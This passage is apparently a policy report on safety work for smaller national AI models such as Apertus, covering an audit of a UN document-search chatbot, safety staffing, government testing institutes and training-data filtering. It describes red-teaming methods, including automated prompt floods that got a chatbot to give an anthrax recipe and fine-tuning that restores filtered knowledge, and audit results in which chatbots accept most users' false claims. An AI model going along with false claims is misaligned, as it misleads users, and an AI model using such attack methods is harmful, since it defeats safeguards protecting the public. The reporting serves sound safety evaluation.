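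The Apertus system corrected eight of the 110 false claims when no political remark accompanied them. The auditors count the other 102 as acceptances, a rate of 92.7%. GPT-5's rate was 81.8%, so both systems have this weakness. The count is also harsh, because an answer that only says the documents do not cover the subject corrects nothing and so probably counts as an acceptance.

A system that has not found the right passage has little basis for rejecting a false claim. The auditors therefore looked separately at the questions each system had answered correctly when the claim was true, which they call the calibrated subset. Apertus had only 15 such questions and accepted the false claim in eight of them (53.3%). GPT-5 had 24 and accepted 13 (54.2%). With so few questions, the true rate for Apertus could plausibly lie between 30% and 75%, but the results give no sign that GPT-5 is better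 at rejecting users' false claims once it has the answer. Much of the 92.7% may reflect poor use of the documents more than a tendency to agree.

The political remarks did not make either system more likely to accept false claims. Apertus corrected 10.0% of the false claims that came with a right-wing remark and 10.9% of those with a left-wing one. GPT-5 corrected noticeably more claims when a remark was present, perhaps because the remark marked the subject as disputed. The auditors found no political lean in either system, although a test with 110 questions could miss a difference of several percentage points.

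### Leaving the safeguards to the deployer

In Apertus 1.5, the Swiss team has largely kept to its policy of leaving jailbreak resistance to whoever deploys the model. Anyone with the weights can remove such resistance. Xu and colleagues included only about 16,000 refusals among 3.7 million training conversations, though later training stages also teach safe behaviour. They describe the model's limited abilities as the main defence against malicious use. That is reasonable for weapons development, which is hard, but it does little against misinformation. Even a weak model can write a false post about a politician, and both clear failures on HarmBench were of this kind.

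The argument about removable safeguards applies less to a visitor to a UN website, who can only type questions. Trained refusals would have been worth having against that visitor. The case for leaving them out is that they can make a model less useful, and that an operator can update a separate filter without retraining anything.

When Hernández-Cano and colleagues ran HarmBench on a range of models, the larger Apertus model gave harmful answers 31.9% of the time. EuroLLM-22B, another fully open European model, did so 8.0% of the time, and Google's Gemma 3 27B did so 49.4% of the time. EuroLLM may also refuse more legitimate requests, which HarmBench does not measure. Still, the differences suggest that Apertus's weakness on this test comes at least partly from its team's priorities, and that developers with small budgets can avoid it.

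An institution that deploys a national model has to define what its system should refuse, install filters (ready-made ones exist), write test questions about its own documents and check whether the automatic judges are reliable. It must repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the search program or a filter. UNICC had a lead machine learning scientist and the help of an EPFL laboratory that had helped to build Apertus. The canton of Geneva contributed money, and EPFL credits the International Computation and AI Network with facilitating the collaboration. Even this team's summary included a figure from an automatic judge that could not read almost half of the answers. A municipal office with one software engineer would be unlikely to notice such a problem.

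Dandapani and colleagues have published their code and tests, which should save the next institution much of the effort. But the tests use commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write questions and judge answers. This was easy to accept for public World Bank documents but would be harder for the canton of Ticino, whose documents are often confidential. The canton installed its translation tool in-house for that reason, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. An office like that would need judge models it can run on its own machines.

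### Recommended fixes and the limits of one case

The auditors' simplest recommendation is to detect off-topic questions before they reach the model. The system should decline borderline questions when the search returns only weak matches. To reduce factual errors, it should check the claims in both the user's question and its draft answer against the retrieved passages. For harmful requests, the auditors suggest filters before and after the model, more refusal training and a specific safeguard against false stories about named people.

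These proposals are sensible, but the auditors report no results for a system that includes them. It is also unclear how much the proposals would add, because the auditors recommend putting a refusal classifier in front of the model but describe such classifiers as part of the existing system. The auditors attribute the gaps to immature safety training, filters and search controls rather than the underlying model. This is only partly convincing, because GPT-5 did much better with the same search program. A large part of the difference must therefore come from the models as their developers supplied them, including their safety training.

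Stricter filters could also make the Apertus system decline more questions that the documents do answer. It wrongly declined less than 5% of these, about the same rate as GPT-5. A single anecdote about another public Apertus chatbot suggests that the UN system's tendency to answer too much is not common to everything built on Apertus. SwissCommunity's *Apertus Switzerland offers the world a Romansh speaking AI model* describes how ZüriCityGPT, which answers questions about Zurich's city website, was unable to say how many armed police the city has, while GPT gave a figure.

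The audit covers one system with one set of documents, mostly in English, and each test was a single question with no follow-up. The auditors did not test what happens when someone hides instructions in a document. Both models have newer versions, and Apertus 1.5 might do better or worse. GPT-5 also had far more investment in safety, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from money and how much from the Swiss team's choices. Testing an open-weight model from a rich company in the same system would help separate the two.

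The tests also leave out the people who would use the system. An expert on World Bank lending might spot a grant assigned to the wrong country, while a journalist probably would not. Hernández-Cano and colleagues say they still have to study Apertus with professionals and the public.

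## Who employs the people with safety skills, and can public institutes fill in?

UNICC was able to audit its Apertus system because a laboratory at EPFL contributed experts. Most institutions would have to hire or borrow such people, and there are not many. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff work on technical AI safety, meaning research into making models behave safely and checking that they do. About 500 more work on policy, advocacy and other non-technical questions.

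### Where the researchers work

The estimate for technical staff is based on a list of 70 organisations, 67 of which are still active. The table groups the active ones by type of employer.

| Type of employer | Technical safety staff | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Large labs (Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15, Meta 5) | 90 | 15% |
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | 8% |
| University groups | about 130 | 22% |
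| Non-profits, start-ups and others | about 330 | 55% |

Taken at face value, the list shows that the large labs employ only about one in seven of these people, fewer than universities do. But it covers only teams that do safety research full-time, including interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. When a reader asked why the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so small, the author replied that many more of their staff might work on safety some of the time. The list also leaves out most of the work that goes into a safe product, since it mostly excludes engineers who train a model to refuse, build its filters, investigate abuse or guard its weights. The large labs' lead is probably greatest among these engineers, and nobody seems to have counted them.

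Even for researchers, the numbers are rough. Each organisation's headcount is an intuitive guess based on its team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications. One reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people instead of 30. Another noticed that the estimates for past years were all higher than in a similar count from 2022. If the new count is too low to the same degree, the true total for 2025 would be about 900 to 1,200. Part of the increase arises because the new method assumes that every organisation has always had its present number of staff. Still, 600 looks more like a minimum than a midpoint. The 2022 count of 300 also missed some organisations that already existed, so the field has probably grown more slowly than the two totals suggest.

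Smaller developers hardly appear in the list. It has no entry for ETH Zurich, EPFL, MBZUAI, LG, Mistral or Z.ai, and the only technical group in China is at Peking University. Some of these organisations do safety work, as the tests of Apertus show. The author may have overlooked them, since the list leans heavily towards Britain and the United States. Smaller developers also probably have few people who work only on safety. The engineer who filters the data may also help run the training, and will drop the safety work first when the training goes wrong.

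### Pay

Pay helps explain where people go, although public figures are scarce. According to The Indian Express, staff at the UK institute, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), and many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Offers of that size presumably go to the most sought-after researchers, so the typical difference will be smaller, but those are also the researchers a country would most like to have testing its models. No comparable figure seems to exist for safety researchers at universities. Most universities pay well below the institute's maximum, and doctoral students, who do much of the research in a university group, earn a fraction of it.

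Shares can matter more than salary. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-founded the UK institute, sold an early stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and The Indian Express reported in 2026 that the company could soon be worth $900 billion. A university or a ministry cannot offer shares like these, and its rules may require recruits to give up shares they already own.

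### Many beginners, few supervisors

The supply of beginners is growing fast. Fellowships that train people in safety research will probably produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. That is three to four times the number of technical posts in the 2025 count, and would still be well above the true number if the count missed half of them. Many of the programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so the graduates are not weak candidates.

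MATS, a well-known programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and that 10% founded safety organisations. Less prestigious programmes probably place fewer of their graduates. The 80% includes every kind of safety employer, so it doesn't show how many people joined large labs, universities or national developers.

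Employers have too few senior researchers to supervise junior ones, so they hire people who can already work alone. This leaves many graduates without a job. A smaller developer could more easily afford a recent graduate than a senior researcher, but without a senior researcher it has nobody to tell the graduate which tests matter or whether the results make sense.

There is a separate shortage of information security skills. Nearly half of the AI-lab vacancies on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, called for these skills, and very few programmes teach them. The board advertises only selected jobs, so the share among all vacancies may be different. Still, a smaller developer hiring a security engineer will probably have to compete with the large labs.

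Lending experienced people would ease the shortage of supervisors faster than training more beginners. South Korea already provides research staff as part of its support for the companies building its national models, and EPFL's work for UNICC was effectively a loan of staff. Some recruits to the UK institute describe their time there as a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. If they return to large labs, the government will have had their skills for a few years without adding much to the expertise available to smaller developers.

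### A red team in the public service

A country that cannot give each developer its own red team could keep one in government for them to share. The UK AI Security Institute is the best-known candidate for this role. Its roughly 100 employees were recruited from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The Indian Express describes four of them trying to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a recipe with a list of equipment. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot.

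Few smaller developers could do this themselves, because it requires attack software, people who can recognise a working recipe, and permission to handle one. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that testing for national security risks depends on expertise that only bodies such as the British and American institutes have, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Microsoft was announcing agreements with both institutes at the time, so she may have said this partly out of courtesy. Still, a university consortium surely needs such help if a company of Microsoft's size wants it.

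A shared red team would still replace only part of what a large lab has. The UK institute reports the faults it finds, and the company repairs them. A smaller developer without post-training engineers could receive an excellent report and be unable to fix many of the faults in it. The institute also keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. There are good reasons not to publish a working attack, but developers without access to the private research learn nothing from it.

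### What the money buys

The British government has put £360 million (about $480 million) into its institute, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) will receive about $10 million in 2026. The British figure appears to cover several years, so the two are not directly comparable, though journalists often set them side by side. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts CAISI's annual funding at about one-eighth of the UK institute's, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million (£60 million) a year. The gap may widen, because the autumn 2026 Budget gave the UK institute another £120 million, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026).

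A budget of £60 million for about 100 people is £600,000 per person, several times the top salary, so most of the money must go on something other than pay, presumably including computing and research grants. A smaller country that hires 20 good testers without also funding these is unlikely to get a fifth of the British results. Even Britain relies on companies for part of what it needs. The same Budget set aside £165 million for work on AI and biological threats, and techUK reports that this comes with up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic.

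The Trump administration recently renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A director hired in April was fired within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. AP found in November that the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, which members of Congress had begun asking about in August. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report that three senior officials would move to the White House. Critics told AP that political considerations could now influence the centre's findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more money.

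For a smaller developer, the loss of the publications probably matters most. A university in another country could not ask CAISI to test its model, but it could read about the faults CAISI had found in other models and check its own for them. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill in June to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding. Such a law would make the centre's position more secure, but would not necessarily make it publish again.

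### South Korea tests its models after release

South Korea's AI Safety Institute comes closer than Britain's to serving national developers. By August 2026 it had evaluated 42 models from Korean and foreign companies, all of them after release, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?*. South Korea has no legal or institutional channel for companies to submit unreleased models for inspection.

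The Ministry of Science and ICT defended this record by saying that governments very rarely publish evaluations of commercial models. It called South Korea's institute the exception because the institute had published its results for Kanana, a model from the Korean internet company Kakao. The ministry credited Britain with only two such projects, both joint ones with the United States. That count seems too low, since Money Today itself describes a published British test in which an OpenAI model completed a simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts.

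The Kanana evaluation was also an easy test. In December 2025 the ministry announced that Kanana Essence 1.5 had scored higher on several safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Both of those models date from 2024 and were easy to beat by then. A government that wants its country's AI companies to succeed also has a reason to publish good news about them. The scores may still be correct, but a list of the faults the institute found and what Kakao did about them would have been more useful to other Korean developers.

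Testing after release is least useful for open-weight models such as LG's, because any fault the institute finds will remain in every copy people have already downloaded.

### How many countries can test models?

The institutes run some joint tests, including multilingual ones, but countries differ widely in what they can do alone. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compares 24 countries using public documents up to 31 August 2026. One of its 22 indicators covers red-teaming, tests of complete systems, and safety audits. Each country receives the highest tier whose conditions it meets.

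| Tier | What a country needs |
|---|---|
| S | Published red-teaming results for a specific model, published tests of a whole system or agent, and arrangements for assessing models before release |
| A | Published red-teaming results and system tests; or system tests, pre-release arrangements and official guidance on testing |
| B | Published red-teaming results alone; or pre-release arrangements with either system tests or official guidance |
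| C | Pre-release arrangements, system tests or official guidance |
| D | None of these |

Fewer than 40% of the 24 countries (at most nine) reached tier S or A, while 16 reached those tiers for their ability to write and update AI standards. The World Internet Conference says progress in testing is uneven because testing depends on specialist teams, steady investment and tools that take years to build. This is plausible, since a ministry can adopt an international standard without employing anyone who knows how to attack a model.

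The tiers measure published evidence, so they are a loose guide to skill. Results from any domestic organisation count, including companies, so the United States could score well because of the large labs' own reports even if CAISI closed. One published red-teaming study is enough for tier B. France, Germany and Italy may get credit for pre-release arrangements because EU law counts for them, whether or not they have people to carry out those arrangements. A country that tests in secret will score too low.

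Two published tests can be enough for tier A, so probably well under nine countries have a sizeable team to lend. The sample leaves out Switzerland, so it does not show what help the Apertus team could get at home. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance belongs to the group that wrote the comparison and is the kind of body it assesses. However, the conference publishes the conditions for every tier, so others can check the results, and it warns readers against treating them as a ranking.

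### Testing by permission

Testers also need access to models. The UK institute has no legal power to demand it and relies on voluntary agreements with the companies. In 2026 it became clear that these agreements also depend on the US government.

In June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both for every customer, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*. The restriction was temporary, but on 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the UK institute. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, told a parliamentary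 committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had access to the new model. Britain had not lost all access to new models, since OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release only days earlier.

Later that month Anthropic and OpenAI released several more models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a report that the White House had asked both companies to withhold them from the British testers until US agencies finished their own review. Access returned after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Indian Express, British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, so it is unclear how much testing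 it missed.

Testing before release gives a company the chance to fix a fault before anyone can exploit it, so even a short interruption of seventeen days can matter. The institute could presumably have used the public versions of the models in the meantime, except for Mythos 5.1, which was available only to approved partners. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that when Bloomberg asked Narayan how durable the new arrangement was, he replied that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

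Access before release may come too late. According to Inc. Russia, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned at the end of November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. Governments would then learn what the models can do long after the companies had started to rely on them.

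If the best-funded institute in the world can lose access this easily, a smaller country should not count on having any. In April, the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's original Mythos model for testing. Institutes can test open-weight models without anyone's consent, but the United States may neglect these models. At a White House meeting in August, officials and company executives discussed giving government testers up to 30 days with the most sensitive closed models before release. Money Today reports that they also discussed leaving out open-weight models. A scheme that did so would not help smaller developers that publish their weights.

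### Domestic developers or the most capable models

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who write in a personal capacity, argue that the UK institute can no longer count on early access and should do more within the UK. They want it to help set the requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, so that the national accreditation service can certify British firms that meet them. They also suggest making Inspect, the institute's free testing software, a standard tool for the industry. The institute would then train a sector of testers instead of doing all the testing itself.

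Cavanaugh and Camilleri's argument is partly about industrial policy. They cite a government estimate that the British testing industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, and the firms that sell the tests would benefit most directly. Smaller developers would benefit if certified tests became cheap and easy to compare, but a university with a fixed grant would still have to pay for them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that the new role would need a political decision to widen the institute's remit, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff.

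A more direct argument for putting domestic developers first is that a large lab already has its own red team, so an institute's testers add to work that would happen anyway. A national developer may have no red team, so a week of an expert's time there would probably uncover more faults that nobody else was going to find. The government also has a particular responsibility for models it pays for and puts into its own services.

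The argument for concentrating on the most capable models is that they could do the most harm. People in Britain use American models, and so do criminals who attack British companies. The UK institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. A small national model is very unlikely to complete such an attack. An institute that spent the year checking a national model for invented facts could miss a much greater danger.

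Testing the leading models also gives early warning about the models that smaller developers build on. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the delay was six to ten months. A dangerous ability that testers find in a closed model today may therefore appear in a freely downloadable model within half a year. The short delay also makes losing access to closed models less serious, since an institute without agreements can study roughly the same abilities in an open-weight model a few months later.

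The argument for testing the leading models seems stronger for Britain, which has close ties to the large labs and no major AI developer of its own. It's harder to see why every country should do the same. South Korea or Switzerland would probably gain little from being the third or fourth government to test the same American model, assuming they could get access, and nobody else is likely to test their national models as carefully. This division of labour only works if the countries with access share what they learn. For now, CAISI has stopped publishing and the UK institute keeps much of its work private, so relying on them would be a considerable risk.

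South Korea could start by testing the models it is paying for before their release, which would not require the consent of a foreign company or government. Its institute has already tested 42 models, so it evidently has people who can do the work. The state supplies the chips the competing companies train on, and it could make early access for the institute a condition of the next delivery.

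## Can smaller developers collect and clean training data as well as the large labs?

Developers can't withdraw a model's weights once they are published, so much depends on the data they choose before training starts. The Apertus team has documented that choice in unusual detail. It trained two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The larger model was trained on up to 4,096 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips at a time. Hernández-Cano and colleagues put the main run at about 6 million chip-hours, excluding failures and downtime, and estimate that the same run would now take about 90 days.

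### From the open web to a training set

The team took nearly all its text from collections that others had assembled, mostly from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has copied web pages for many years. About 60% of the text is English. The rest comes from FineWeb-2, a public collection with pages in 1,811 languages. For the 20 largest of these languages, the team used classifiers to select the best third of the pages, and later in training only the best tenth.

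The team then removed text from websites whose owners had objected to its use by AI developers. Owners state in a small file, robots.txt, which crawlers may copy their site. Developers who respect these files usually check them only when they copy a page, so a page copied in 2015 stays in the collection even if the owner objects ten years later. The Apertus team applied objections retroactively. It took the million English and the million non-English sites that contributed the most text and read their robots.txt files as they stood in January 2025. If a site blocked any of the main AI crawlers, the team deleted everything from that site back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens. Sites that had no robots.txt file or had gone offline stayed in, so the collection may still include text whose owners never gave permission.

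To remove personal data, the team searched for email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers and replaced each with a neutral marker. This takes little effort because all three have a fixed format. The search would miss names, home addresses and medical histories, which have no fixed format. The team did not search code or mathematical text because the patterns raise too many false alarms there.

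To filter out toxic text, the team trained a small classifier for each of nine languages on public examples of racism, sexism, religious hatred, contempt for disabled people and violence. It then deleted the 5% of documents in each language with the worst toxicity scores. Using the same share for every language is crude, since some presumably have more abuse online than others.

Only nine of the 1,811 languages had a toxicity filter, and the rest include major languages. Russian, the largest language in FineWeb-2 with 13% of the documents, had no filter, and neither did Japanese, with 8%. The eight non-English languages that had one account for about 53% of the documents. The classifiers are tiny and take little compute to run, so the team probably lacked labelled examples of abuse in the other languages.

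Hernández-Cano and colleagues also did not apply the English filter to two large collections of educational pages, because they reasoned that choosing educational text already removes most toxic text. These two collections supplied nearly all the general English text for roughly the first 5 trillion and the last 3 trillion tokens of the larger model's training. Choosing educational text probably does remove crude insults, but it is less likely to remove a racist essay written in a scholarly tone.

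For post-training, the team gathered roughly 4 million example conversations from public collections whose licences allow redistribution and commercial use. It checked the licences by hand and excluded material that did not qualify, such as that from Reddit and Stack Exchange.

To measure the effect of the licence check, the team trained an early version of the smaller model on Tulu 3, a well-known public collection, with and without the check. With the check, the average score on 13 benchmarks fell from 0.466 to 0.435. Most of the loss came from two versions of one general-knowledge exam. On the stricter version, the score fell from 0.513 to 0.253, about what guessing would give on questions with four options. Filtering example conversations by licence is unlikely to have erased that much knowledge. More likely, the model lost practice in giving answers in the format the exam requires, and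 the team could correct this with a modest amount of properly licensed data. Scores also fell on two safety-related tests, one on recognising veiled hate speech (0.642 to 0.598) and one on social stereotypes (0.443 to 0.417).

### Training a model not to recite

A model that reproduces its training text can expose private details or infringe copyright. To prevent this, the Apertus team used a training method called the Goldfish objective, which other researchers proposed in 2024.

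Ordinary pretraining adjusts the weights to make each correct next token more probable. The Goldfish objective leaves some tokens out of this calculation. It minimises

L(θ) = −(1/|G|) · Σₜ Gₜ · log P_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here θ denotes the model's weights, xₜ the token at position t, and P_θ the probability the model assigns to that token given the earlier tokens. Gₜ is 1 if the token counts and 0 if it does not, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. If every Gₜ is 1, this is the ordinary objective.

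For Apertus, Gₜ is 0 for 2% of tokens. The model still uses these tokens as context for later ones, but it isn't trained to predict them. When generating a passage from its training data, it therefore has to guess a token every few lines, and a wrong guess tends to make the rest of the output diverge from the original.

A program chooses which tokens to leave out based on the 50 tokens that come before, so identical copies of a passage always have the same gaps. If the gaps were random, the model could learn from the second copy what it had missed in the first.

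The team tested the method on the passages from old books that it had planted in the training text, each appearing between one and 128 times. It gave each model the start of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens the model generated with the original, on a scale where 1 means identical. Both Apertus models scored about 0.18, roughly the score for two unrelated books, and the number of repetitions made almost no difference.

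That result alone doesn't prove that the Goldfish objective works, because 128 copies of a passage are very little among 15 trillion tokens. Smaller experiments with 83 billion tokens provide better evidence. An 8-billion-weight model trained in the ordinary way almost perfectly reproduced passages that appeared 128 times in its training data, scoring about 0.97. With the Goldfish objective, the same design scored no more than about 0.35. It also did slightly better on most ordinary benchmarks, so the protection seems to reduce ability little or not at all.

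The method fails on famous texts. Of 10,672 planted passages, 22 scored 0.7 or higher, and all of them came from works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. Many copies of these works are online, with different line breaks or spacing. A single extra line break changes the calculation and moves the gaps, so the model can learn from one copy the words that fall in another copy's gaps. Song lyrics and news agency reports also circulate in many slightly different versions, so the protection may be weakest for some of the texts whose owners are most likely to complain.

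### What Apertus 1.5 changed

Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, continues the training of the first version. The team added 4 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger one, including images and sound. According to *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, Swiss AI's download page for the smaller model, the team again applied opt-outs retroactively, but this time "where possible".

Continuing from old weights saves a lot of computing, but it also keeps old mistakes. If the first version learned something from a page that the filters missed, training the second on cleaner data will not reliably remove it. The same problem affects people who ask Swiss AI to delete their personal data. In response to these requests, Swiss AI updates its data filters and publishes new weights at least twice a year, and it urges users to download them every six months. It provides no output filter that could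 block the information in the meantime.

### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

None of the filters that Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe is designed to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Selecting educational pages may even increase the share of such knowledge, since virology lectures count as educational. The best evidence that a developer could filter it out comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute.

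The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The models differed mainly in how strictly the researchers had filtered weapons-related biology out of the training text. To avoid handling real secrets, they used harmless facts, such as how certain viruses mutate, that are close to dangerous ones.

The filter worked in two stages. A program first searched every document for terms from a list that a language model had drawn up from 24,453 scientific papers. More than 90% of documents contained at most one of these terms and passed immediately. A classifier then determined which of the rest to remove. The most thorough version took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips and added 0.83% to the computing needed for training. A project the size of Apertus could easily supply this extra computing.

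On multiple-choice questions about the filtered subjects, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered ones 34% to 37%, compared with 25% for guessing. When the models had to evaluate each answer without seeing the alternatives, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered ones did about as well as guessing. Filtering did not noticeably reduce general knowledge. However, these models are fairly weak, and even the unfiltered one had limited knowledge of the filtered subjects.

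The more important result for open weights is that the filtered models resisted relearning the removed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on the same kind of papers that they had filtered out, and the resistance lasted through 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps.

This attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect attackers to struggle mainly with finding good material. The collection they used, which includes questions and papers chosen by experts, cost its creators more than $200,000. That cost would be a serious obstacle for a lone amateur, but not for a government or a well-funded group.

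Filtering training data also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies. When the researchers gave the filtered models a relevant passage, the models answered questions about it well. An institution whose system searches documents, like the one at the UN computing centre, therefore has to control what is in those documents. A second technique, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful subjects, and it did help when the passage was supplied. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

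Filtering also seems to work poorly against toxic behavior. O'Brien and colleagues point to experiments in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke than models trained with it. They suggest that a model can learn rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes from almost any text, because neither requires precise knowledge, whereas the details of a virus appear in few documents. If they are right, the Apertus team put its effort into the kind of filtering that protects least against misuse. Removing abusive text is still worthwhile because it makes the model less likely to produce abuse unprompted.

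### Newer methods

Three studies from 2026 suggest that developers could filter knowledge more thoroughly, though two tested this only on small models and the third study's method suits closed models better.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, which lets a developer remove a dangerous sentence and keep the rest of the page. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the filtered model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the compute. Token filtering had a stronger effect on larger models.

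Rathi and Radford found that models trained with their filtering method learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, despite a common worry that a model cannot refuse questions it does not understand. One version of the method leaves the unwanted tokens out of the training calculation, as the Goldfish objective does with every fiftieth token. The Apertus training program can already do this, so the hard part would be deciding which tokens are dangerous.

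In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) at EPFL filtered out medical text and also, between ordinary training steps, adjusted the model's weights to make it worse at predicting such text. With a model of 1 billion weights, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to restore the lost ability as after filtering alone. The Apertus team, which includes Jaggi, has the expertise to try this at full scale. It is still unknown whether the method works at that scale, or for subjects that overlap more with useful knowledge.

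*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a model that keeps dangerous knowledge but answers questions about it only after a special marker, which the operator's software inserts for approved users. This could suit a large lab that wants to serve vaccine researchers. It offers little protection for open weights, because anyone who runs the model can insert the marker.

Large labs have had mixed results with filtering training data too. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a review by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), cites a finding that filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. The review concludes that filtering works for whole fields of science but less well for narrow topics. It is also unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

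Casper and colleagues also describe a problem that probably hurts smaller developers most. A developer may discover that a filter is faulty only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again. A large lab can train many trial models first and can repeat a run that fails. A university with one slot on a national supercomputer will tend to choose filters it already knows won't harm the model's abilities, and put off trying experimental ones.

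Some developers do not yet filter their training data for specific dangers. The developers of Beam, a language model described in November 2026, removed duplicates, sexual content and personal data from its training text, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists detection of individual harms as future work.

### Closed websites, licences and experts

Smaller developers depend on text that other people have collected, and website owners are blocking access to some of it. Most of these owners seem to be targeting the large labs. Of the English documents that Hernández-Cano and colleagues counted as lost to opt-outs, 82% came from sites that block OpenAI's crawler and 44% from sites that block Anthropic's. But 64% came from sites that also block Common Crawl. A large lab has its own crawler and can offer a publisher money, while a university that relies on Common Crawl loses the text.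 The counts date from January 2025, and more sites have probably added blocks since.

Prices for licensed text are rarely public. Press reports in early 2024 put Google's agreement with Reddit at about $60 million a year for the text of one website. That is nearly half the value of South Korea's entire support package for its competing national consortia. The figure is old and Reddit is unusually large, so it's a poor guide to what a regional newspaper would charge. Still, a smaller developer could not license many archives at similar prices.

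Open collections are the obvious alternative. The table shows the main ones in the Apertus mixture, with the amount of text each contributed.

| Collection | Contents | Billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, larger version | educational web pages in English | 4,815 |
| FineWeb-2, best or random third | web pages in other languages | 3,557 |
| DCLM-Edu | more strictly chosen English web pages | 1,619 |
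| MegaMath Web | web pages about mathematics | 260 |
| StarCoder | computer code with permissive licences | 235 |
| Clean Wikipedia | encyclopaedia articles | 33 |
| Institutional Books | out-of-copyright books | 29 |
| EuroParl and ParaDocs | texts with their translations | 21 |

The main problem seems to be a shortage of good text, not of text overall. The team could throw away two thirds of the non-English pages and still have 3.6 trillion tokens. But DCLM-Edu, the collection that improved the model most in trials, was too small for the whole run, so the team saved it for the last 3 trillion tokens. Books and encyclopaedia articles, which editors have checked, come to about 60 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the total. The books are also old, because recent ones are under copyright.

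Text written by experts for training is even scarcer. Even the filter in *Deep Ignorance* depended on expert work, since O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier partly on papers that specialists had sorted for the $200,000 collection. A smaller developer can apply for access to that collection and copy the filter for biology, but for another field it would first have to find specialists to sort the papers. A large lab can pay for such work whenever it needs it, and can also learn from its users' conversations. But $200,000 is not much for a government, which could pay for a similar collection in a field such as chemistry and share it with every developer it trusts.

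Smaller developers get much of their specialised training data from larger companies. About 447,000 of the example conversations used to train the Swiss model Apertus, including some meant to teach safe behaviour, come from a collection published by Nvidia. This saves its developers a lot of money, but Nvidia has decided what many of the examples teach and could stop publishing them.

### Documentation and local knowledge

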